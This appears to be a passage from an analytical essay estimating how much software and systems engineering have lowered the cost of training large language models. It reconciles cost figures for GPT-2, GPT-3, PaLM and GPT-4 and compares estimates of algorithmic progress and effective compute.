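Renting would be a poor choice for the longest runs. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's GPUs cost about $400 million to buy. *Report on frontier model training* estimates about $500 million for the hardware, and Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million. All three are well below $1.4 billion in rent, although the buyer would also pay for almost five years of electricity. Salary costs would grow too, and the figures in the table exclude them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs for four large models.

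Erdil and Besiroglu also considered the reverse case, modern parallelism on old chips. Using a simulator, they estimated that 16 million NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards, the kind used to train a famous image classifier in 2012, could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. The cards would cost about $5 billion. GPT-4 needed about a fifth of that compute, so training it in the same time would take roughly 3.4 million cards costing about $1 billion. The simulator assumes ideal conditions, and several of the card's specifications are guesses. Still, the estimate suggests that with good enough parallelism, a large training run on slow chips would be possible, though expensive.

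### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in GPT-3's central estimate of $23 million:

| Input | Central value | Changed to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-batches per copy | 156 | 1 | $1.3 billion |
| Number format | FP32 | 16-bit | $5 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $0.54 to $3.38 | $8 million to $52 million |
| Number of GPUs | 880 | 88 to 4,000 | $15 million to $60 million |
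| Matrix multiplication speed | 90% of FP32 peak | 95% to 70% | $22 million to $29 million |
| GPU-hours between failures | 50,000 | 8,000 | $28 million |
| Hours lost per failure | 2.5 | 0.5 to 10 | $22 million to $26 million |
| Fused kernels | none | all | $21 million |

Micro-batches affect the estimates most by far. The central estimate includes them because they are the technique a 2017 team would most likely have worked out for itself. Number format is the next most important technical input. A team that started at the end of 2017 and used mixed precision would have paid about as much as OpenAI did, though its run would still have taken about five months on 880 GPUs.

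The price range extends from the amortized cost of GPT-3's hardware and energy to the $12 million total that Ivanov and colleagues cite for the real run. The ratio of 4.3 is the same across this range.

The estimates for PaLM and GPT-4 depend mainly on what counts as 32-bit training. Switching off TF32 would raise GPT-4's central estimate from $190 million to more than $1.2 billion. The number of A100s is disputed, but it hardly affects that figure.

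### Common errors

Comparing peak speeds, the easiest mistake to make, would put the cost of training GPT-3 in FP32 at $42 million even with later parallelism. That is about three times the estimate based on speeds that programs actually reach. Even large matrix multiplications can run well below peak speed. In Singh and colleagues' tests, one of AMD's MI250X processors reached 65% of its peak.

Another mistake is to remove software that the real run never used. FlashAttention did not exist in 2020, so applying its threefold speedup of GPT-2 to GPT-3 would wrongly add more than $10 million to the estimate. Speedups also depend on the baseline. Ivanov and colleagues reported a speedup of 1.3 times over general-purpose frameworks, but only 1.08 times over Microsoft's hand-tuned version of BERT.

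It is easy to count a loss twice when using MFU. The earlier estimate of about $8 million for training GPT-3 with 16-bit arithmetic came from multiplying its real cost by the idle factor for 880 GPUs. But the real cost already includes the time that OpenAI's GPUs spent waiting, so that estimate counts waiting time twice. Starting from the GPUs' working time instead gives $5 million. Speeds that include recomputation also need correcting, so Google multiplied NVIDIA's published figures by 0.75 before comparing them with PaLM's MFU.

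A speedup also lowers cost by a smaller percentage than it raises speed. Ivanov and colleagues estimate that their methods could save $3.6 million, or 30%, on a $12 million GPT-3 run. But a program that runs 1.3 times as fast costs 23% less, which would save $2.8 million. Their methods made BERT as a whole only 1.19 times as fast, and that speedup would save $1.9 million on the GPT-3 run.

If only one GPU per copy of GPT-4 worked at a time, the training run would cost $8 billion to $30 billion. The lower figure uses Patel and Nishball's estimate that the weights and optimizer data take up as much as 10.8 TB, enough to fill 135 A100s. The higher figure uses the 360 A100s calculated earlier. Nobody would start such a run, so neither figure measures what later software saved.

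## Checking the estimates against the falling cost of GPT-2

Nobody has trained GPT-3 with 2017 software, so we can't check the estimates directly against a measurement. The nearest substitute is GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, because developers have repeatedly matched its performance and published what they spent. The price fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. Better use of the chips probably accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.5 in that 600-fold fall, and cheaper hardware and smaller training computations account for the rest. But GPT-2 is small enough to train without model parallelism, so we can use its cost to check only part of the GPT-3 estimate.

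### What each retraining matched

The series comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who calculated that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| Date | Chip time | Cost | Training text | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3s for 168 hours | $43,008 | WebText, perhaps 100 billion tokens | the original |
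| 2024 | about 195 H100-hours (calculated) | $672 | FineWeb-Edu, under 30 billion tokens | score on HellaSwag |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s for 3.04 hours | $73 | FineWeb-Edu, about 8.8 billion tokens (calculated) | score on CORE |
| March 2026 | 8 H100s for 2.02 hours | $48 | ClimbMix | score on CORE |

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) published the 2019 price of training GPT-2 within months of the model's release. The paper took the number of chips and the training time from Reddit comments by GPT-2's developers and multiplied them by Google's list price of $8 an hour.

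Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short passage. The 2026 models come from nanochat, his small training program, and match GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. The $73 model scored 0.2585 and GPT-2 scored 0.2565. According to Mintlify's documentation of nanochat, the $73 model trained for 16,704 steps of about half a million tokens, with 12 tokens per parameter. That implies about 730 million parameters by nanochat's count, roughly half as many as GPT-2 has.

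These comparisons are looser than same-result comparisons, which require the same loss. A model can match GPT-2's test scores because its training text resembles the tests. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, while OpenAI gathered GPT-2's text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The choice of text greatly affects the price. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists a switch to another dataset, ClimbMix, as the change that cut training from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in March 2026. According to RepoPilot, the record ten days later was 1.65 hours, which comes to about $40 at the same hourly price.

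The fall in cost is still large with a different type of rental. At the lower rates for machines that the provider can take back at any time, training GPT-2 would have cost $12,902 in 2019 and about $20 in January 2026, a fall by a factor of about 650.

### Two ways to divide the fall

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might break down:

- cheaper hardware: 6
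- better learning algorithms: 5
- optimizations, meaning software that uses the hardware better: 2.5
- better data: 8

Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, and the hardware factor is seven years of that growth. The other three factors are guesses. Byrnes makes data the largest factor because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, and educational text should help with those more than pages linked from Reddit. Byrnes presents the split as a quick check that the factors could plausibly multiply to 600, so the 2.5 isn't a measurement of software progress.

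Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, works from prices and operation counts instead, and covers only the years from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach starts from a cost of $50,000, the top of a range of $43,000 to $50,000, and removes two known savings. Hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation at peak speed, and Karpathy's run needed about 3 times fewer operations. Whatever is left must come from elsewhere:

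- Expected cost in 2024: $50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 = $1,515
- Actual cost: $672
- Residual: $1,515 ÷ $672 = 2.25

The post rounds the hardware factor to 10, which would give 2.5, but the published 2.25 follows from 11.

This residual measures the change in MFU, the only term left in the cost formula after accounting for training compute, peak throughput and price. A residual of 2.25 means that the 2024 run used 2.25 times as large a share of its chips' peak speed as OpenAI's 2019 run did.

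The residual excludes gains from low-precision arithmetic because the hardware factor already includes them. Google's TPUs already multiplied in BF16, and the H100's peak throughput is also for low-precision numbers.

### The H100's peak speed

Gundlach's hardware factor compares the computing speed that a dollar an hour could rent in 2019 and 2024. A TPU v3 device offered 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour in 2019, and an H100 offered 1,979 TFLOP/s for $3.44 an hour in 2024. But the H100 figure appears to be the rating for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, for which the H100's 16-bit peak is half as high, at 989 TFLOP/s.

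With the dense peak, the hardware factor halves and the residual doubles:

- TPU v3: 420 ÷ 8 = 52.5 TFLOP/s for each dollar per hour
- H100, dense: 989 ÷ 3.44 = 287.5
- Hardware factor: 287.5 ÷ 52.5 = 5.5
- Residual: $50,000 ÷ 5.5 ÷ 3 ÷ $672 = 4.5

The starting cost should also be $43,008 rather than $50,000, if 32 devices ran for 168 hours at the $8 per device-hour used in the hardware factor. The higher figure raises the residual by 16% for reasons unrelated to software. Correcting it lowers the residual to 3.9.

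The dense peak also agrees better with Byrnes's hardware factor. At nanochat's price of $3 per GPU-hour, an H100 offers 6.3 times as many dense operations per dollar as the TPU did, which almost exactly matches seven years of 30% annual growth. With the sparse peak, the factor would be 12.6.

### Four chips or one

A larger error could come from confusing chips with devices. Strubell and colleagues and Karpathy both write that GPT-2 trained on 32 TPU v3 chips, and both price each chip at $8 an hour. But Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) explains that $8 an hour bought a device with four chips. The article corrects the same mistake for XLNet, another 2019 language model. An entrepreneur had put its training cost at $245,000 by applying the device price to each of 512 chips, and the correct figure was $61,440. If OpenAI used 32 chips, they made up only eight devices,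 and GPT-2 cost $10,752 to train.

The table in Strubell and colleagues can't settle this because it contains the same error elsewhere. It lists a cost of up to $6,912 for training Google's BERT on 16 TPU v2 chips for 96 hours. That works out to $4.50 per chip-hour, but $4.50 was the hourly price of a four-chip device.

Other evidence points to 32 devices. Synced cites a report in The Register that GPT-2 trained on 256 TPU v3 cores at $256 an hour. Each device has eight cores, so 256 cores make 32 devices, which cost $256 an hour at $8 each. In the forum discussion *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, a commenter quotes an exchange whose participants first assumed 256 whole TPUs at $2,048 an hour, then corrected the number of TPUs to 32 and estimated a total of $43,000.

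A similar model from 2019 also used a machine of about this size. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute trained Grover-Mega, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, for two weeks at $0.30 per core-hour. The total of $25,000 implies about 250 cores. The later accounts of GPT-2 therefore probably use "chips" loosely to mean devices, and $43,008 remains the list price.

The residual under each assumption, with Gundlach's threefold saving in operations, is:

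| Starting cost | H100 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s | H100 peak of 989 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (Gundlach's figure) | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| $43,008 (32 devices) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| $10,752 (32 chips) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bottom row would mean that software did not improve in five years, or got worse. The best-supported combination, 32 devices and the dense peak, gives 3.9.

### How much computation GPT-2 needed

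The least certain input is the number of operations in OpenAI's run, because OpenAI didn't publish how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, which was about 40 GB, or roughly 10.7 billion tokens. Gundlach uses about 10 passes, the number Karpathy gives. In its database, Epoch AI calls 12 the most credible value and 20 a reasonable average of the possibilities, and mentions one paper that gives 20 or 100.

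The length of the run limits the possibilities. Dividing the operations by 32 × 168 hours gives the speed of each device, and no device can exceed its peak of 420 TFLOP/s:

| Passes through the text | Training compute (FLOP) | MFU on 32 devices | MFU on 32 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 11% | 44% |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 14% | 57% |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 24% | 94% |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 118% | 473% |

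A hundred passes would have been impossible on either machine. Twenty would have been practically impossible on 32 chips, but easy on 32 devices.

Gundlach rejects 20 passes because they would push the residual below 1, which would mean that software had become less efficient. But that result depends on using the sparse peak speed. With the dense peak and a starting cost of $43,008, 20 passes give a residual of 1.6, so 20 passes are still possible. Choosing the number of passes by whether the result looks reasonable would have hidden the error in the peak speed.

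GPT-2's MFU may have been as low as 11%, even on TPUs. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, reached only 20% a year later, which is in the middle of the range for 32 devices. A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that optimizations could have gained a factor of 10 since GPT-2, because TPUs reach about 95% of their peak on a pure matrix multiplication and GPUs only about 60%. But the commenter allows that OpenAI's run may have been inefficient.

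### The fall in full

Karpathy's later runs used the same type of chip as the 2024 run, so the second part of the fall involves no uncertain comparison between a TPU and a GPU. The $73 run did 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s. That is 494 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 50% of the dense 16-bit peak. If the 2024 run used 30 billion tokens, it reached about 39%. Taking 100 billion tokens for the original GPT-2, the whole fall divides as follows:

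| Period | Fall in cost | Cheaper hardware | Fewer operations | Higher MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 64 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| **2019 to January 2026** | **589** | **6.3** | **21** | **4.5** |
| Byrnes's split | 600 | 6 | 40 | 2.5 |

The 3.5 in the first row is lower than the residual of 3.9 because cutting the tokens from 100 billion to 30 billion saves slightly more than a factor of 3. The operation count for GPT-2 also leaves out attention, which would add about 10% with the layers and width that Schwartz lists in *scaling gpt2*. Including it would lower the total gain in MFU from 4.5 to 4.1.

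Byrnes's 40 is the product of the factors for learning algorithms and data, since both reduce the number of operations needed for a given score. The calculation matches Byrnes's guess on hardware but divides the rest differently between operations and MFU. The number of passes GPT-2 made through its text could explain the whole difference. If it made 20, the saving in operations rises to 44 and the gain in MFU falls to 2.1, close to Byrnes's figures.

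Byrnes and Gundlach disagree more about the role of data. Gundlach attributes a factor of perhaps 2 to 4 to better text alone. Gundlach also thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by collecting more text of the same quality, going through it once and choosing a better balance between model size and data. Whichever of them is right, these gains don't come from systems engineering.

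The 2- to 4.5-fold gain in MFU supports the view that OpenAI's early runs left a lot of their chips' speed unused. It neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate that GPT-3 would have cost 4.3 times as much with 2017 software, because the GPT-2 series covers changes after 2019, while the estimate goes back from 2020 to 2017. Most of the estimated extra cost comes from 32-bit arithmetic and idle pipeline stages.

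### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, gives a more controlled measurement for the years since 2024. Programmers compete to train a model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from the FineWeb dataset, using one server with eight H100 GPUs (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*). The main track uses a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The hardware, data and target stay the same, so the runs can be compared by how long they take to reach the same result.

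METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 training-time records between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR 2026). Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's design, later ones more from changes to attention and parallelization, and the most recent more from changes to the optimizer and kernels.

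Gundlach used AI models to estimate the number of operations in each record run and found that it fell almost as fast as the training time. Everything else, including higher MFU and faster number formats, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. A simple check on the first part of the competition gives the same factor. According to the project's description, reposted on Trendshift, training time fell from 45 to 3 minutes while the number of tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Time fell by a factor of 15 and tokens by a factor of 13.7, which leaves a factor of 1.1.

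However, the 1.1 is a net figure, and individual software changes gained more. One record came purely from upgrading PyTorch, a gain Byrnes puts at 9%. Another came from adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for efficient attention, and METR reports a 30% speedup. Together, these two changes would make training 1.4 times as fast. Part of FlexAttention's gain may come from skipping attention operations. Some changes that reduced the number of tokens probably made each token slower to process, since a better optimizer can be worth using even if it lowers tokens per second.

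There was also little left to gain because the starting program, Karpathy's llm.c, already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, as Gundlach points out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that by the time the record reached 3 minutes, contributors had added 8-bit arithmetic for the model's last layer and a more efficient exchange of gradients. Gundlach found a larger gap between the fall in operations and the fall in time on a second track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters.

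The speedup is much larger when it includes older improvements such as BF16 and FlashAttention. METR cites an estimate by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, with these included, training on fixed hardware has become 707 times as fast since the original GPT-2. Whitfill finds that the operations needed fall by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. If that rate holds for all seven years, it accounts for a factor of 27 to 41 and leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for faster processing, close to Byrnes's guess of 20 for a careless first version. Number formats alone could account for most of this remaining factor, since an A100's 16-bit peak is 16 times its ordinary 32-bit peak. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPUs that already multiplied in BF16, so a baseline without BF16 is slower than the software OpenAI had.

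METR contrasts Whitfill's 707 with a figure of about 75 from Gundlach, but the two measure different things. Dividing Gundlach's $50,000 by $672 gives 74, so the 75 seems to be the fall in cost up to 2024, including savings from cheaper hardware.

### Why GPT-2 can't test model parallelism

GPT-2's weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 24 GB, which fits easily in an H100's 80 GB of memory, so plain data parallelism is enough. The $73 run would therefore cost the same without any method for splitting a model across chips. Each copy of GPT-3 needs at least 88 V100s, so going without those methods could make it dozens of times more expensive to train.

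The effect on GPT-2 is zero because of the model's size, so averaging it with figures for larger models would make no sense. Gundlach similarly explains that companies invest in better parallelism and attention kernels, despite the small measured savings, because much of this work makes it possible to train larger models, which a price series for a small model can't include.

In 2019, GPT-2 was still slightly too large to train with ordinary software on a 32 GB GPU. GPUs now have enough memory to remove that obstacle, which counts as hardware progress in a cost comparison.

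The recent runs also avoid most of the other problems of large clusters. All eight GPUs are in one server, so no gradients cross a slower network. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a run of 24 GPU-hours has about a 0.05% chance of interruption, while GPT-3's 3.55 million GPU-hours would include about 70 failures. A comparable price series for a model of GPT-3's size starts only in January 2024, with SemiAnalysis's tests of NVIDIA's software, when tensor and pipeline parallelism were already standard.

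## Systems gains in measures of effective compute

The GPT-2 price series includes gains from better use of the chips, because a run that wastes less chip time costs less. But the best-known estimates of AI progress count operations instead of dollars, so they leave out most gains from systems engineering, or record them as faster hardware or a larger computation.

For a fixed result, such as a given loss, progress per dollar is the product of three factors, each relative to a reference year:

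**progress per dollar = peak FLOP per dollar × utilization × capability per FLOP**

Peak FLOP per dollar is the advertised chip speed a dollar buys, and utilization is model FLOP utilization (MFU). Capability per FLOP doubles when developers need half as many operations for the same result. For GPT-2, between 2019 and January 2026, peak FLOP per dollar rose by a factor of about 6, utilization by about 4.5, and capability per FLOP by about 21.

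Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the growth in capability per FLOP. If today's methods need a third as many operations as those of 2018, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ in 2018 terms. Utilization doesn't appear in this definition, but it helps determine how large a run a developer can afford:

**training compute = spending × peak FLOP per dollar × utilization**

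A developer who doubles utilization and spends the same amount can train with twice as many operations. This doubles effective compute, but the increase looks the same as if the developer had bought twice as many chips. If the developer instead does the original run for half the money, effective compute doesn't change.

### Studies that count operations

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how many operations it takes to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, or by half every 16 months. The best network in the comparison needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

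In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (May 2020), Hernandez and Brown list lower-precision arithmetic, higher GPU utilization and better kernels as gains they did not count. They counted operations because arithmetic had usually limited their own research more than memory or communication had. This was no longer true of the largest runs. GPT-3, whose paper came out the same month with Brown as first author, was trained at only a fifth of its chips' peak speed.

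Counting operations can also make a method look better than it is. The Evolved Transformer saved 36% of the operations but only 9% of the training time on P100s.

Hernandez and Brown also report that in the DAWNBench competition, the cost of training to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later classifier, fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for that accuracy fell only tenfold over four years. The drop in cost also reflects cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better utilization. Dividing 184 by 10 wouldn't isolate those effects, because the two figures cover different periods.

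Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Training compute grew by a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 25. They assume hardware improved at the pace of Moore's law, which accounts for a factor of only about 8 in the growth of training compute. They attribute the remaining factor of almost 40,000 to spending and parallelization together. Using more GPUs requires both the money for them and a way to make them work productively on one problem, and the estimate doesn't separate the two.

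Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected 231 language models and fitted a formula in which the loss depends on parameters, tokens and year of publication. A newer model reaches a given loss with fewer parameters or tokens, so its effective numbers are higher than its actual ones:

**effective compute ≈ 6 × effective parameters × effective tokens**

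By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, although no model in the data achieved a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

The formula has no input for the number format, the chips or the training time, so the 22,000 excludes direct gains from low precision and utilization. Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention as a recent innovation, but their method can capture the benefit of its speed only indirectly, through the longer contexts it made practical, which lower the loss. By the paper's rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts could be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Some of the benefit of a faster kernel may therefore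 be counted as algorithmic progress.

### Chip speed, chip count and training time

The growth of training compute can itself be divided into factors. Epoch AI did this for 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute at the time:

| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
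| Utilization (22 models) | about 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

Total training compute grew 4.17x a year. The first three factors multiply to only 3.6x, because many models lack data on one or more of them. More chips and longer runs account for almost three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They make a run bigger and more expensive, but don't improve progress per dollar. Training time may be growing more slowly now, since a separate Epoch AI estimate puts its growth at 1.4x a year since 2020.

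Epoch AI left the utilization figure out of its main analysis because it is based on few models and would explain only about 7% of the growth. With so few models, the result depends heavily on which training runs are compared. Utilization rose by a factor of about 1.2 a year from GPT-3 (20% in 2020) to Llama 3 (38% to 43% in 2024), but it fell from PaLM (46% in 2022) to Llama 3.

Chip speed in this split is the peak for the number format that the developer used in training. If the format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores for chips that benefit from them. Gains from lower precision therefore count as hardware progress, even when the chip stays the same. For GPT-3, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on V100s would look like this:

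- Peak speed: from 15.7 to 125 TFLOP/s, or 8 times higher
- Utilization: from 60% to 20%, or 3 times lower
- Useful speed: from 9.4 to 24.6 TFLOP/s, or 2.6 times higher

The split would show much faster chips and much worse utilization, although only the software had changed.

Most of this effect probably came before the period in the table. When Epoch AI starts the data in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.41, probably because developers were moving from 32-bit to 16-bit training. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found a factor of 1.36 for chips compared only in 16-bit arithmetic. That is close to 1.41, which leaves little room for gains from changing formats after 2018. But Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database gives growth in raw operations per second of only about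 20% a year, which leaves more room for those gains.

The newest number formats are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many recent leading models were among the rest. If a developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic and the split assumed 16-bit, the gain would appear as higher utilization or not appear at all.

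Some of the compute figures are also based on an assumed utilization, so they can't show whether software improved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that when researchers can't count a model's operations, they multiply chip time by peak speed and a typical utilization of 30% to 50%. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, 2,500 V100-days at an assumed 30% give 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At GPT-3's utilization of 20%, the same chip time would give 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The database also counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

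The same systems gain can therefore end up in different places:

| Systems gain | In the operation counts of Hernandez and Brown and Ho and colleagues | In Epoch AI's split | In a price series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels | not counted directly | utilization | lower cost |
| 16-bit arithmetic | not counted | chip speed | lower cost |
| Faster recovery from failures | not counted | utilization | lower cost |
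| Model parallelism | not counted directly | mostly number of chips | nothing, if the model fits on one chip |

### Algorithms that gain more at larger scale

Capability per FLOP may also depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) tested where the 22,000-fold gain could have come from. The researchers first undid later improvements one at a time in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, including changes to the optimizer, the normalization and the way the model encodes word order. Most of these improvements saved less than half of the computation.

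The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, predicts that the modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of network before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made to transformers since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. According to the paper, each version's components work well together, so putting one old part into a new model does more damage than replacing all the parts at once. Multiplying separate gains also failed for the systems methods considered earlier, though for different reasons.

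The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. Above an estimated minimum of 1.9, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale:

**growth in advantage = (growth in transformer compute)^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1)**

The exponent is about 0.39, so ten times as much compute makes the transformer's advantage over LSTMs about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. This increase needs no new invention, so a developer who switched to transformers in 2018 and changed nothing else would still gain a larger advantage with every larger run.

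Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the gains are:

- LSTM to early transformer: 352
- Better balance between model size and text, following Chinchilla: 3.7
- Everything else in the estimate: 2.6
- Total: about 3,360

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. The last figure includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other studies.

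The obvious weakness of the 22,000-fold estimate is its extrapolation. Its first author, Anson Ho, points out in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The way gains depend on scale could change at larger scales. In the paper's sensitivity test, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives a total gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Researchers also know little about how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap.

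The paper compares its estimate of 77 for the transformer's advantage at 2017 budgets with a factor of 60 that it credits to Ho and colleagues. This supports the estimate less than it appears to, because Ho and colleagues only cite the factor of 60, which comes from Hernandez and Brown's comparison of two translation models. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the transformer is 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 46.

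The two totals also cover different periods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* dates both the 3,360-fold and the 22,000-fold gains from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a gap of 6.5 times. But Ho and colleagues date their 22,000 from 2014. At their rate of about 2.8 times a year, the full eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000 times, and the gap would be 28 times. Better training text and better ways of dividing text into tokens might explain a factor of about 5. The rest would have to come from improvements the researchers didn't test, or from errors in either estimate.

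### Credit for making larger runs possible

If algorithmic improvements yield larger gains at larger scale, software that makes larger training runs possible also raises capability per FLOP. Measures of effective compute have no separate factor for this contribution from systems engineering. They count the extra operations as training compute and the transformer's larger advantage as algorithmic progress.

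GPT-3's training run, for example, would have cost about 4.3 times as much with 2017 software, so OpenAI's budget would have paid for roughly 4.3 times fewer operations. By the formula above, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have been about 1.8 times smaller (4.3^0.39). Effective compute, measured against an LSTM, would therefore have been almost 8 times lower (4.3 × 1.8). This estimate is probably too high, because a smaller model would have needed less model parallelism, which would have reduced the penalty from using older software.

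The extra factor of 1.8 also depends on the comparison with an LSTM. Most of it disappears when the comparison is with an early transformer, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found nearly the same exponent for old and modern transformers. The paper shows that measured progress in general depends on the baseline. A sequence of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

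Systems engineering deserves only part of the credit for the larger run, which also required enough chips, money and text. Crediting each factor with the whole gain would count it several times. Engineers might also have found a substitute for the later software. A 2017 team that worked out micro-batches could still have trained GPT-3 in about two years, so for that model the later software mainly saved time and money.

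The transformer partly owes its success to hardware. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a text one after another, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which suits chips with thousands of arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues suggest that their estimate could understate the transformer's value because the design may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively.

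Some changes to model design lower capability per FLOP to save memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes multi-query attention, a 2019 method that shares keys and values among attention heads. The method made long contexts practical, but models with it performed worse at a given context length. It would therefore look like a loss of efficiency if we counted operations at that fixed length.

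### Amodei's fourfold yearly estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress amounted to a factor of about 4 a year. His examples included better model designs and more efficient ways of running a model on the hardware. Byrnes argues that the estimate probably counts some systems work twice.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a company buys more chips and utilization drops from 60% to 40%, because the larger cluster is harder to use. Engineers then bring it back to 60% and report a gain of 1.5 times. If the company had doubled its chips, the correct calculation would be:

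- New chips with the old software: 2 × 40 ÷ 60 = 1.33 times the useful computation
- After the engineers' work: 1.33 × 1.5 = 2 times

The gain of 1.5 applies to the 1.33. The doubling in the company's training compute already includes that gain, so multiplying the doubling by 1.5 to get 3 counts the gain twice.

In the other example, a new chip supports a lower-precision format. Engineers make the format work in training, which cuts the cost by a factor of 1.3. The chip's higher peak speed per dollar already includes this saving, so adding it to algorithmic progress as well counts it twice.

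Byrnes also argues that systems gains can't sustain such a rate for long, because utilization can't exceed 100%. GPT-3's utilization was 20%, so perfect software could gain at most a factor of 5 on the same chips and in the same format. At a factor of 4 a year, software would reach that limit in about 14 months.

Byrnes reads the estimate as implying a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years. Commenters on the essay objected that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not an average since 2018, and that progress might have sped up as companies hired more researchers. Byrnes accepts that it might have sped up slightly but doubts that it was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find. One commenter also assumed that Amodei's figure included better training data, which Byrnes considers unlikely given the wording.

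A more favourable reading is that Amodei meant the total fall in the cost of reaching a given result. The passage describes the gains in dollars and treats new hardware as having the same effect as better algorithms. It contrasts the factor of 4 with an earlier rate of 1.68 a year, which is Hernandez and Brown's result, and notes that the earlier rate leaves out "efficiency and hardware". With both included, a factor of 4 needs no double counting:

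- Cheaper computation, according to Epoch AI: 1.3
- Higher utilization, according to Epoch AI: 1.1
- Fewer operations, according to Ho and colleagues: 2.8
- Product: 4.0

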